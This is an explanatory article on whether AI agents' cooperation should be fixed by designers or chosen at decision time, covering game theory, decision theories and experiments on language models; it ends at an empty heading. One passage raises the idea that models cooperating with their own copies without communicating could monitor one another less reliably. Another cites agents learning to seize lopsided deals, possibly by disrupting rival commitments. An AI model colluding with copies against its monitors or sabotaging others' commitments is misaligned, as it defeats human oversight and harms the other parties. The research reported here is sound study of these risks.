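# Should cooperation be fixed into an AI agent in advance or chosen when it acts?

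## What is the difference between fixing cooperation in advance and leaving it to the agent?

An AI agent often has to deal with agents that serve other people. Its designer, the person or organisation that builds or instructs it (economists say "principal"), can either settle beforehand how it will treat those agents or let it decide when it meets them. Researchers compare these options mainly with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Agents that each choose their own best action sometimes all end up worse off than agents that follow a cooperative rule.

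Firms already face the choice. When a firm authorises a language-model agent to negotiate for it, the agent's offers and acceptances directly set the terms of the contract, as *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out, and in procurement a systematic error can repeat itself across a great many suppliers. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, describe two firms whose agents carry out a software project together. Each agent can put in effort, or can contribute nothing and still enjoy the finished product. If nobody can observe or enforce effort, the situation resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give it these payoffs:

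| | Agent B cooperates | Agent B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is what firm A gets and the second is what firm B gets. The agents act once, at the same time, and never meet again, so neither has a reputation or a future deal to protect.

If B cooperates, agent A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation for A, meaning that it gives A a higher payoff whatever B does. The same is true for B.

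A best response is an act that earns at least as much as any alternative, given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of acts in which every player is making a best response, so nobody gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this table, but it earns each firm 1, while mutual cooperation would earn each firm 3. Moving to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The agents cannot get there by changing one at a time, because the first to cooperate would drop from 1 to 0. They also wouldn't stay there, because each could gain 1 by defecting.

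### Who chooses, when, and by which payoffs

People who propose to "build cooperation in" usually mean several changes at once, and these have different effects. The designer decides instead of the agent. The decision is made ex ante, meaning before the situation arises and based on the expected results of the whole policy, instead of when the agent acts, based on the information it then has. Often the standard changes too, from the firm's own payoff to a joint payoff such as the sum, which is 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 when one side defects and 2 for mutual defection.

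If the only change is that each firm, rather than its agent, decides a week earlier whether the agent will cooperate or defect, the dilemma remains. Each firm chooses by its own profit, without seeing what the other ships. Firm A faces the same four possible outcomes as its agent did, and shipping a defector earns it one more whatever firm B ships.

A designer can also leave the choice to the agent at decision time and change only the payoffs. Huang and colleagues model a "prosocial" agent as one that maximises its own payoff plus λ times the sum of everyone's payoffs (its own included), where the designer sets λ. In the table above, if the agent's partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 + 6λ for cooperating and 4 + 4λ for defecting. If the partner defects, it gets 4λ for cooperating and 1 + 2λ for defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases when λ exceeds ½, so the agent cooperates every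 time even though it is free to defect. It also earns its firm nothing when it meets a selfish agent, which is why Huang and colleagues want methods for certifying an agent's cooperativeness to its counterparts. A firm that picks λ in secret to maximise its own profit will pick zero.

Changing the game can also produce cooperation without changing the agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* discusses mediators, which choose acts for the agents that delegate to them, and contracts that transfer payoffs according to what agents do. Neither requires an agent to value anyone else's welfare. Suppose an enforceable contract makes an agent that defects against a cooperator transfer 2 to it. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2 instead of 4, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so a purely selfish agent cooperates. This works only if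 somebody can observe the defection and enforce the transfer, which nobody can do in the software project.

Deciding ex ante makes a difference by itself when other agents respond to the policy an agent has adopted. The trust game, which Conitzer and Oesterheld also discuss, shows this with a single selfish player, the receiver. A sender can keep $10 or pass it to the receiver, in which case it triples to $30. The receiver can then return any part of it. Once the receiver has the $30, keeping everything is best. But if the sender knows the receiver's policy, "return $15" is a better policy ex ante than "keep it all". The sender passes the money to a receiver who will return $15, and each ends with $15. The sender passes nothing to a receiver who will keep it all, so that receiver gets nothing. Which choice is best therefore depends on when it is judged, even though the standard is always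 the receiver's own money.

The proviso matters because if the sender cannot tell the two receivers apart, a promise to return money does not lead the sender to send any, and the receiver who keeps everything does at least as well from either standpoint. The same holds for the two firms, which chose their agents in secret, so the other side could not respond to the choice.

### Leaving the choice open is also a policy

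A policy is a rule that determines what an agent will do in each situation, including how it responds to other agents. "Always cooperate" is a policy. So is the conditional rule "cooperate if the other does", which an agent can follow only if it has some way to learn what the other will do. "Do whatever is best when you get there" is also a policy. A designer who installs it has fixed how the agent chooses and what counts as best. If the agent uses the usual dominance reasoning and the standard is the firm's own payoff, the designer can tell from the payoff table beforehand that the agent will defect.

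This means that no designer can avoid choosing in advance. A firm that says it left the decision to its agent has chosen the policy under which, in this game, two such agents earn 1 each. Designers can still disagree about how much the policy should leave open. "Always cooperate" leaves nothing open, while a prosocial agent with λ above ½ works out its own action from payoffs that somebody else set, and would act differently in a game with different payoffs.

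There are good reasons to leave many decisions to the agent. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) argues that successful delegation requires discretion as well as alignment, a point it traces to Max Weber in 1922 and that economists' principal-agent models tend to neglect. Early work on robots contains a version of this idea. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) studied "off-line design", in which designers set laws in advance that let many programs coexist, and worked out the case of mobile robots. Such a law restricts what a robot may do and lets it choose among the actions that remain. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) considered the laws that let all agents achieve their goals and proposed choosing the one that constrains them least. Their reason was that an agent whose abilities or objectives change can then find a new way of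 behaving without getting in the others' way.

That advice is hard to apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which offers a single choice between two acts. Any law that secures cooperation there has to remove the option the agent would otherwise take. Most real tasks mix the two situations. An agent on the joint software project has many decisions to make about how to write the code, which the designer has good reason to leave to it, and one about whether to do its share.

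### One designer or several

If one company builds both agents and cares about their combined payoff in the table, it can fix both to cooperate and get a total of 6. One agent could gain by defecting, but that doesn't matter because neither agent gets to choose.

Much of the early work on social laws assumed something close to this. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that the theory takes for granted that agents will obey the law their designer supplies, but that some laws may be irrational if each agent has a different designer. "Always cooperate" is such a law in the table above. The designer of agent A gains 1 by shipping an agent that breaks it, and loses 1 by shipping one that obeys it if agent B does not. Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994), in *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation*, had instead started with varied, self-motivated agents in systems that nobody designs centrally. Their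 example was the personal digital assistant, a handheld device of the time. IBM might have built yours, and another company your neighbour's.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes a related distinction between the perspective of a planner, who wants a whole population to do well, and that of an individual, who wants to do well among others. It also separates "vertical" coordination, between an agent and the principal it serves, from "horizontal" coordination, between several principals whose preferences all count. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) proves that vertical success does not guarantee horizontal success in games where each principal hands all decisions to its own agent. The proof assumes perfect control, meaning that each agent has exactly its principal's preferences and always makes a best response.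 The paper measures the gap between the principals' average payoff and the best available average, divided by the gap between the average if all principals got their highest payoff at once and the average if all got their lowest.

For the two firms, this share is (3 − 1) / (4 − 0), or one half. Sourbut and colleagues show that it can be made arbitrarily close to 1 in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives almost the maximum payoff and mutual defection almost the minimum. Principals can therefore lose nearly everything even when their agents are obedient and competent. The proof concerns agents that make best responses when they act, and the model ignores how principals might react to each other's choice of agent. It therefore does not show that principals who could install some other policy would do equally badly.

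### Agents that want almost the same thing

Letting agents choose for themselves can cause trouble even when they share a goal rather than compete as the firms do. Conitzer and Oesterheld show this with a version of the Traveler's Dilemma, a game that the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994.

Two agents provide a service. Each chooses a quality level for its part, a whole number from 0 to 7, and the overall quality *q* is the lower of the two levels. Humanity is not a player and cares only about *q*. Each agent's payoff is *q* plus a bonus, which is ε if its level is lower than the other agent's, ε/2 if the levels are equal, and zero if its level is higher. In the worked example, ε is 4.

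If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10 and leaves the other with 6, so 7 and 7 is not an equilibrium. The same is true of any shared level *k* above 0, because each agent gets *k* + 2 and one that goes a step lower gets *k* + 3. Unequal levels are not an equilibrium either, because the agent with the higher level always gains by going one step below the other or, if the other is at 0, by matching it. At 0 and 0, each agent gets 2, and one that raised its level would get 0. This is the only equilibrium, and it gives humanity the worst possible service. Common learning algorithms that use only the learner's own payoff would end up there too, according to Conitzer and Oesterheld, so training the agents against each other does not solve the problem by itself.

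The argument does not depend on the length of the scale, so it also applies when alignment is closer to perfect than it may look with a bonus of 4 on a scale of 7. With levels from 0 to 1,000 and the same bonus, each agent's payoff stays within 4 points of humanity's, but the agents still undercut each other all the way to 0. Sourbut and colleagues prove a corresponding result for their own version of the game. As the number of levels grows, the agents' preferences become almost identical while the share of welfare lost approaches 1.

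The same numbers also apply to two agents that each perfectly serve a different part of humanity, where the two parts disagree slightly. A single designer could solve the problem by installing "choose 7" in both agents. But here there are two designers, so fixing the policy faces the same obstacle as before. A designer who expects the other to ship an agent that chooses 7 does better by shipping one that chooses 6.

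### The designer's point of view and the agent's

Conitzer and Oesterheld distinguish the external viewpoint of someone choosing a program for an agent from the internal viewpoint of the agent that has to act. The external viewpoint is simpler. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other programs and then acts for the player. The players' choice of programs can be analysed using ordinary Nash equilibrium. Cooperation can be an equilibrium of the program game even though it is not an equilibrium of the original game.

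Conitzer and Oesterheld remark, however, that this approach avoids the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason, and "requires the original players (the designers) to be rational" instead. The program may be very simple. One example cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise, so it only has to compare two texts and doesn't need to understand the game. The designers did all the strategic thinking earlier, when they decided what to submit. Conitzer and Oesterheld allow that this may be appropriate, since people are in the position of designers. They still want a theory of the agent's own reasoning, for both practical and theoretical reasons. Ideally, in their view, a learning system would find out for itself that it could use a cooperative program.

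Rational designers may also fail to coordinate, because these games usually have several equilibria and rationality alone does not determine which one to aim for. Each designer might pick a policy from the equilibrium that is slightly better for its own side, and the two policies together may not form an equilibrium and may lead to a bad outcome.

The same situation can look quite different to an agent than to its designer. Suppose the receiver in the trust game is an AI agent, and the sender can run a copy of it before deciding whether to pass on the $10. The designer knows that the sender will test the agent's policy, and so chooses one that returns money. The agent sees $30 and does not know whether it is the real receiver or the copy under test. Returning money brings about the real transfer if the agent is the copy, but is only a loss if it is the real receiver. To decide, the agent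 needs a probability that it is the copy, and philosophers disagree about how to calculate such probabilities.

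## Will an agent cooperate if it chooses when it acts?

An agent that decides when it acts needs a method for turning its beliefs about the other agent into a choice, and philosophers have developed two main ones. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act it expects to have the best effects. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, so it considers correlations as well as effects. The two methods agree on most ordinary decisions, but they can disagree about the Prisoner's Dilemma when the agents resemble each other.

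### One game, two answers

In the table of payoffs for the two firms, cooperating always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. A CDT agent assumes its act cannot change the other's, so it follows the dominance reasoning and defects, however likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. It defects even against an exact copy of itself, and the two copies earn 1 each.

An EDT agent considers how the other agent is likely to act given each of its own possible acts. Suppose the two agents act alike with probability *q*, whichever act the EDT agent chooses. If it cooperates, it gets 3 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise, an expected payoff of 3*q*. If it defects, it gets 1 with probability *q* and 4 otherwise, an expected payoff of 4 − 3*q*. Cooperating is better when *q* exceeds 2/3. At *q* = 0.9, for example, the agent expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.3 from defecting.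 At *q* = 0.5, its own act is no evidence of the other's, and defecting is better by 1, just as it is for a CDT agent.

This calculation assumes that a match is equally likely whichever act the agent chooses, which need not be true. Let *r* be the probability that the other agent cooperates if this one cooperates, and *s* the probability that it cooperates if this one defects. An EDT agent compares 3*r* with 1 + 3*s*, and cooperates when *r* − *s* exceeds 1/3. Two agents that each defect 95% of the time, independently, will match in about 90% of their encounters. But *r* and *s* are both 5%, so an EDT agent would defect even after a long record of matching, because its choice is not evidence about the other's.

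### Superrationality and copied software

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a similar argument for cooperation, known as superrationality. If both players are fully rational and the game looks the same from either side, they should reach the same conclusion. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each player prefers mutual cooperation. A player who is tempted to switch and collect 4 should expect the other to feel the same temptation for the same reason. The argument amounts to setting *q* to 1. Both players have to accept it, though neither has to be a physical copy of the other. A player who doubts that the other accepts it must still estimate *q*.

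Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium for the cases in between. Their similarity value *b* is the probability, from an agent's point of view, that the other would change its strategy in the same way if the agent changed its own. At *b* = 0 the definition gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at *b* = 1 it gives the best outcome in which everyone plays the same strategy. With the payoffs used here, an agent expects 3*b* instead of 1 if it leaves mutual defection, and 4 − 3*b* instead of 3 if it leaves mutual cooperation. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff in both cases when *b* exceeds 1/3. With the paper's own payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold is 1/2. The threshold of 1/3 for *b* is consistent with the threshold of 2/3 for *q*, because *q* also counts coincidental matches. An agent that copies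 you a third of the time and otherwise tosses a coin will match you two thirds of the time.

The guarantee is weaker for larger groups. With two players and *b* = 0.9, each player's payoff in an equilibrium of this kind falls short of what the best shared strategy would give by at most 10% of the range of payoffs. With eleven players, the limit rises to about 65%, because the guarantee depends on all ten others moving together.

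People hardly ever play against near-copies of themselves, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that software is copied all the time, and different people may each have a copy of the same agent acting for them. The two firms could easily buy the same one. Kundu and colleagues add that users tend to pick from the few most capable models, and that models from different companies learn from overlapping data. Still, two agents built on one model are the same agent only if they also share the same numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions.

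Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies given the same prompt have the same probability of cooperating but may act differently. If an agent already knew that this probability was one half, it would learn nothing about the copy's act from its own. The correlation between their acts exists because the agent does not yet know where its reasoning will lead, and it learns something about the copy's reasoning by completing its own.

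### Why a causal decision theorist still defects

Defenders of CDT can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion. They reply that the two choices are correlated because both agents run the same code, but nothing the agent does now changes what the copy does. Whatever the copy does, the agent loses 1 by cooperating.

The dispute goes back to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. One box contains $1,000. A second contains $1,000,000 if a highly accurate predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. An EDT agent takes only the second box, because people who do so usually find $1,000,000 in it. A CDT agent takes both, because the prediction has already fixed the second box's contents and taking both adds $1,000 either way. A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy has the same structure, with the copy's act in place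 of the prediction.

CDT's supporters have their own example, the Smoking Lesion, in which a gene causes both a liking for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Refusing to smoke would be evidence that you lack the gene, but it would not protect you from cancer. If EDT implies that you shouldn't smoke, it seems to treat a sign of cancer as a cause. Many of EDT's advocates deny that it implies this in realistic versions of the case. A common defence is that you already know about your craving, so your decision adds no further evidence about the gene.

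The two sides in the copy case disagree about whether the agent may reason about defecting while holding the copy's act fixed. An exact, deterministic copy cannot cooperate while the agent defects, but CDT has the agent compare its options as if it could. Some researchers conclude that a different theory is needed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses the idea that an agent should treat exact copies as entirely under its "logical control", and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that agents following either CDT or EDT misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. No argument has settled the matter, so a designer who leaves the choice to a "rational" agent has not yet specified what the agent will do.

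### Repeated play

A CDT agent can cooperate too, if defecting now causes it losses later. Suppose the same two agents play repeatedly, and each values a payoff in the next round at a discount factor δ times the same payoff in the current round. Both play grim trigger, which means they cooperate until one of them defects, then defect forever.

If an agent keeps cooperating, it gets 3 in every round. If it defects, it gets 4 in that round and 1 in every later one, because the other agent punishes it by defecting forever. It therefore gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in each later round. Discounted by a factor of δ per round, those losses total 2δ/(1 − δ), which equals the gain of 1 when δ is 1/3. When δ is higher, cooperating is strictly better at every step. The agents don't need to commit to the punishment in advance either, because once one agent is going to defect forever, the other gets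 1 per round by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

If δ is the chance of another round, agents can sustain cooperation with only a 50% chance of meeting again after each round. But it is also an equilibrium for both agents to always defect. Folk theorems show that repeated games generally have a vast range of equilibria, so self-interest alone doesn't determine which one the agents will play.

In a single encounter δ is zero, so the argument fails. It also fails when both agents know which round is last. Both defect in that round, so they have no future cooperation to protect in the round before and defect there too, and so on back to the first round. The argument fails again if an agent meets a stranger each time and nobody passes on what it did, because it gains 1 from every defection and no later partner treats it any worse.

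Gossip can partly replace meeting the same partner again. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a 2015 model by Moon and Conitzer in which agents on a network hear from their neighbours about defections elsewhere. As conditions gradually changed in the experiments, the number of agents able to sustain cooperation dropped suddenly from all of them to none. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider this too brittle to rely on. Gossip would not help the two firms, whose agents meet once and whose effort nobody can observe.

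### What learning agents do

Most AI agents learn how to choose through training, not from an explicit decision theory. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each act and come to favour the act with the highest estimate. They proved that such a learner can settle on a policy only if it is ratifiable, meaning that the policy chooses only acts that are best for an agent already following it.

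Suppose a learner and its copy each cooperate with probability *c* but draw their acts separately. Under the payoff table, cooperating brings the learner 3*c* on average and defecting brings 1 + 3*c*. Defecting looks better at every value of *c*, so the learner drifts away from cooperation, although both copies would get 3 if *c* were 1. "Always defect" is the only ratifiable policy. Newcomb's problem works the same way if the predictor responds to the learner's policy, because taking two boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking one. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which generalises these environments, notes that one-boxing is still the better policy. Bell and colleagues showed that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that learners sometimes cannot converge to it and so may never settle on a policy.

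If the copy's act always matched the learner's, the learner would record 3 whenever it cooperated and 1 whenever it defected, and would learn to cooperate instead. Conitzer and Oesterheld list several learning methods that lead to EDT-like behaviour. An early example is *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), which models deep-sea robots as independent learners in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma equivalent to Newcomb's problem. The source of the reward can also matter. In *Approval-directed agency* (2019), Oesterheld analysed an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected value of the chosen act. The agent uses one decision theory to choose and the overseer may use another to score, and Oesterheld worked out when each theory describes the agent's behaviour.

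*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* suggests that training of this kind can also change the views a model expresses. It reports an experiment in which Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, played Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. The experimenters sampled 16 responses to each prompt, scored each response by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. With the payoffs they used, if eight of the 16 cooperated, each cooperator would score 1.4 and each defector 2.6. If all 16 cooperated, each would score 3, but that would also be the average, so the training would not reinforce cooperation.

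After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma, it said yes in 18 of 20 samples, compared with none of 20 before training. The experimenters chose the set-up to produce the effect with few resources, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on environments like this one. They expect weaker and noisier pressure towards CDT in more general multi-agent training, though there may be far more of it. The experiment shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure its size in ordinary training.

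### Which theory language models favour

Without such training, recent language models lean the other way. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now known as DTBench. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it contains 407 capability questions, which have correct answers, such as what a CDT agent would do in some situation. Another 130 attitude questions ask what the model itself would recommend and have no correct answer. Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with higher capability scores were more favourable to EDT.

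Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern in recent Claude models, and also that both capability and agreement with EDT rise when a model uses more computation to answer. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 answered 98% of the test's capability questions correctly, which leaves little room for higher capability scores.

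However, "favours EDT" may be the wrong description. Many models mention functional decision theory (FDT), which treats a decision as the output of a function and recommends the output that would have the best results. FDT gives the same answer as EDT in Newcomb's problem. Commenting on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an earlier Claude model, members of the dataset's team said that EDT and FDT agree on almost all of the questions, so the scores fit either theory equally well. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose the option it thought both recommended. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. No expert checked the model's readings of FDT, but these results suggest that it was not simply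 following EDT.

Informal tests give similar results but are easier to misread. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a 2025 blog post, reports the result stated in its title. For *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, the tester put Newcomb's problem to seven models current in early 2026, and all seven took one box. By contrast, about 39% of professional philosophers chose both boxes in a 2020 survey. When the tester cut the million-dollar prize to $1,001, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes. An EDT agent should also switch if the predictor is right 99% of the time, because it expects about $991 from one box and $1,010 from two. At that prize, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if the predictor's accuracy exceeds about 99.95%. Switching is therefore consistent with reasoning from principle, although the post treats it as a sign of the opposite.

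Anthropic is interested in the question partly because of safety. Models that reason like EDT agents might cooperate with their own copies without communicating. That could help the two firms, but it could also make such models less reliable at monitoring one another.

### From stated views to choices

A model that endorses one-boxing won't necessarily cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in a single round of the game, with ten samples for each condition. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The experimenters then told the models how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often giving the CDT argument that it had no control over the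 other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven of ten samples, and never at 100%.

The models that cooperated justified their choice in writing by their own payoff and, as the score rose, increasingly by superrationality. Most did not cite concern for the other player. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect.

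That is a reasonable way to use a number that measures *b*, but the models were poor at telling whether it did. Kundu and colleagues also described scores as coming from particular tests, including comparisons of random coin tosses and die rolls. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Agreement on a genuine test can also mislead. Two models may give the same answers to science questions because the answers are correct, which is little evidence of whether they would defect together. An opponent could also invent a high score. With the payoffs used here, if an agent believed the score and cooperated, the opponent could defect and get 4, leaving the agent with 0.

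## Which commitments made in advance lead to cooperation?

A designer may want to remove an agent's freedom to defect before it acts, because an extra option can hurt you when other people respond to what you might do. Someone who decides alone usually loses nothing by having more options, since they can ignore the ones they don't want. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) credits this observation to the economist Thomas Schelling, in work from 1956 and 1960. Its example is a player who hands the game to an agent with an irreversible instruction to play one particular strategy.

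A commitment is a restriction you accept on your later actions to change what others do. If they would have acted the same way without it, you have given up an option and gained nothing.

### Commitments in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose firm A can bind its agent before the game and firm B learns what the commitment is. If A binds its agent to cooperate, B's agent still does best by defecting, and A gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get without the commitment. If A binds its agent to defect, B's agent defects too and both firms get 1. Binding the agent to choose between the two at random doesn't help, because B's agent still does best by defecting. None of these commitments gives B a reason to cooperate, because they are all unconditional, meaning that A's behaviour does not depend on B's.

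A conditional commitment can lead to cooperation. Suppose B's agent acts first and A has bound its agent to copy whatever B's agent does. B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. A needs the binding because, once B has cooperated, A's agent would get 1 more by defecting.

In the actual game the agents act at the same time, so neither can copy what the other does. But they can respond to each other's commitments if these are already in place. Suppose each firm binds its agent to cooperate if the other firm has made the same commitment, and to defect otherwise. Both firms then get 3. A firm that withdraws its commitment gets at most 1, because the other firm's agent will defect.

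### When an unconditional commitment is enough

Kalai and colleagues describe another game, in which two players want the same indivisible item. If one player insists and the other yields, the player who insists gets the item. Otherwise, nobody gets it.

| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **A yields** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

If A publicly binds itself to insist, B gets 0 by insisting and 2 by yielding, so B yields and A gets 3. A is called a Stackelberg leader, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, because it commits first to the act that is best for itself given how the other player will respond. Committing first helps A here because B's best response depends on what A does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B's best response is always to defect, so committing first to either act doesn't change B's choice.

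The follower can benefit as well. If neither player can commit and they have no convention about who yields, in one equilibrium each insists with probability 3/5 and gets an average of only 1.2. If a leader commits to insisting, the leader gets 3 and the follower gets 2. But both would rather lead, and if both commit to insisting, both get 0.

Dafoe and colleagues give a more cooperative example from traffic, in which a car needs to cross several busy lanes. Another driver will make space only if the car is committed to moving on rather than staying in that driver's lane. Like the receiver in the trust game, the car that commits gets something it would otherwise have been refused.

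### "I will if you will"

Conditional commitments, unlike unconditional ones, can be impossible to keep at the same time. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. The shops can't both keep their promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

The same problem arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each agent's commitment refers to the other's act. If both agents must match each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules, so the rules don't determine which one happens. If one agent must match and the other must do the opposite, no pair of acts satisfies both rules. In 1971 Nigel Howard tried to avoid this circularity with a hierarchy of rules, in which each level responds only to the level below. Kalai and colleagues suspect that the hierarchy found few applications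 because it was complex.

In their own, simpler solution, a commitment device selects an act based on which device the other player has chosen, not on the act that device will produce. Each device must specify an act for every device it could meet, so once both players have chosen, anyone can look up the resulting acts. For example, a shop can promise to match any posted price, because the posted price is part of the competitor's advertisement and doesn't depend on how the promises work out.

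They illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer always defects. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and defects against everybody else. Spouses can also do without a lawyer and choose their own act, which the other side's lawyer cannot see in advance. With the payoffs used here, the results are:

| | B: flexible lawyer | B: tough lawyer | B: cooperates in person | B: defects in person |
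|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: flexible lawyer** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A: tough lawyer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A: cooperates in person** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A: defects in person** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A flexible lawyer does at least as well for A as any alternative in every column, and it does better than the alternatives when the other spouse also has a flexible lawyer. Two flexible lawyers are therefore an equilibrium, and both spouses get 3 from a game they play only once. If the other spouse cooperates without a lawyer, however, the flexible lawyer gets 4 for its client and leaves that spouse with 0. Programs that read each other's code before acting are another kind of commitment device.

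### What the folk theorem allows

Kalai and colleagues proved that, for any game with two players and finitely many acts, a single set of such devices exists with which every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs results from some equilibrium. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of acts, or a lottery over combinations, would produce them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure while the other tried to hold its payoff down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, because a firm can always get at least 1 by defecting and its opponent can prevent it from getting more. The devices are voluntary, since a player can always decline to commit and play the original game.

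In the proof, each player submits a fallback act, a number between 0 and 1, and a plan for both players, which can be a lottery. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result as the lottery draw. Neither player can rig the draw if the other picks a number at random, because the fractional part of the sum is then random too. If the plans differ, both players use their fallback acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the fallback is to defect, so a firm that submits a different plan gets at most 1.

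In one equilibrium, both players cooperate. Another is a lottery in which both cooperate a third of the time and A defects while B cooperates the rest of the time. On average, this gives A about 3.67 and B exactly 1. B gains nothing by refusing, because A's device would then defect and B would still get 1. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because if B's device always defects, A can do no better than to defect as well.

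Being able to commit therefore makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it. The lawyers avoid much of this problem because their menu is so short that one choice is never worse than the others. No choice in the full set of devices has that property. For example, if one firm submits the equal plan and the other submits a plan that favours itself, the first firm gets 1 and would have done better to submit the other firm's plan.

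Talking beforehand can help players coordinate their commitments, even if nothing they say is binding. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office with a large pile of contracts, where a sale takes effect only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They are unlikely to do so by chance but fairly likely to if they can discuss it first. Players can also agree on something fairer than a race to be first. In the game with the indivisible item, each player could seal the number 1 or 2 in an envelope, under a contract that gives the item to A if the numbers match and to B if they don't. Either player can secure an average payoff of 2.5 by choosing at random, whatever the other does.

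The designer of the menu of devices could leave out the bad outcomes. Kalai and colleagues suggest looking for menus that produce only efficient or fair results. In *Commitment Design* (2018), a draft marked preliminary and incomplete, Xiong claims to prove that some commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. That would rule out mutual defection but not the lottery that gives A 3.67 and B 1, because that lottery is Pareto efficient.

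Agents have learned to make lopsided deals of this sort. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) cite an experiment in which an agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from coordination. They expect deployed agents to compete to be the proposer, for example by disrupting the network so that rival commitments don't arrive.

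The theorem also assumes that players know each other's payoffs. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends it to players with private information, such as a firm that knows its own costs. The reachable payoffs must then also be incentive compatible, meaning that no player gains by acting as if it had different information. This requirement sometimes rules out every efficient outcome. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* shows that players can sometimes avoid this problem if their devices can also disclose private information when the other player's device meets certain conditions.

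Kalai and colleagues treat devices as mathematical objects and leave open who would build them. Sun and colleagues, most of whom work for blockchain organisations, describe two ways to make sure software keeps a commitment. One is a cryptographic proof that the agent ran the program it had committed to. In 2023 this was possible for neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made them 10 to 20 times slower. The other, which was more common in practice, is to monitor agents and penalise those that break their commitments. This works badly when a single breach can earn more than the penalty, and Sun and colleagues mention a loss of $20 million from an exploit of this kind.

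### Giving an agent different incentives

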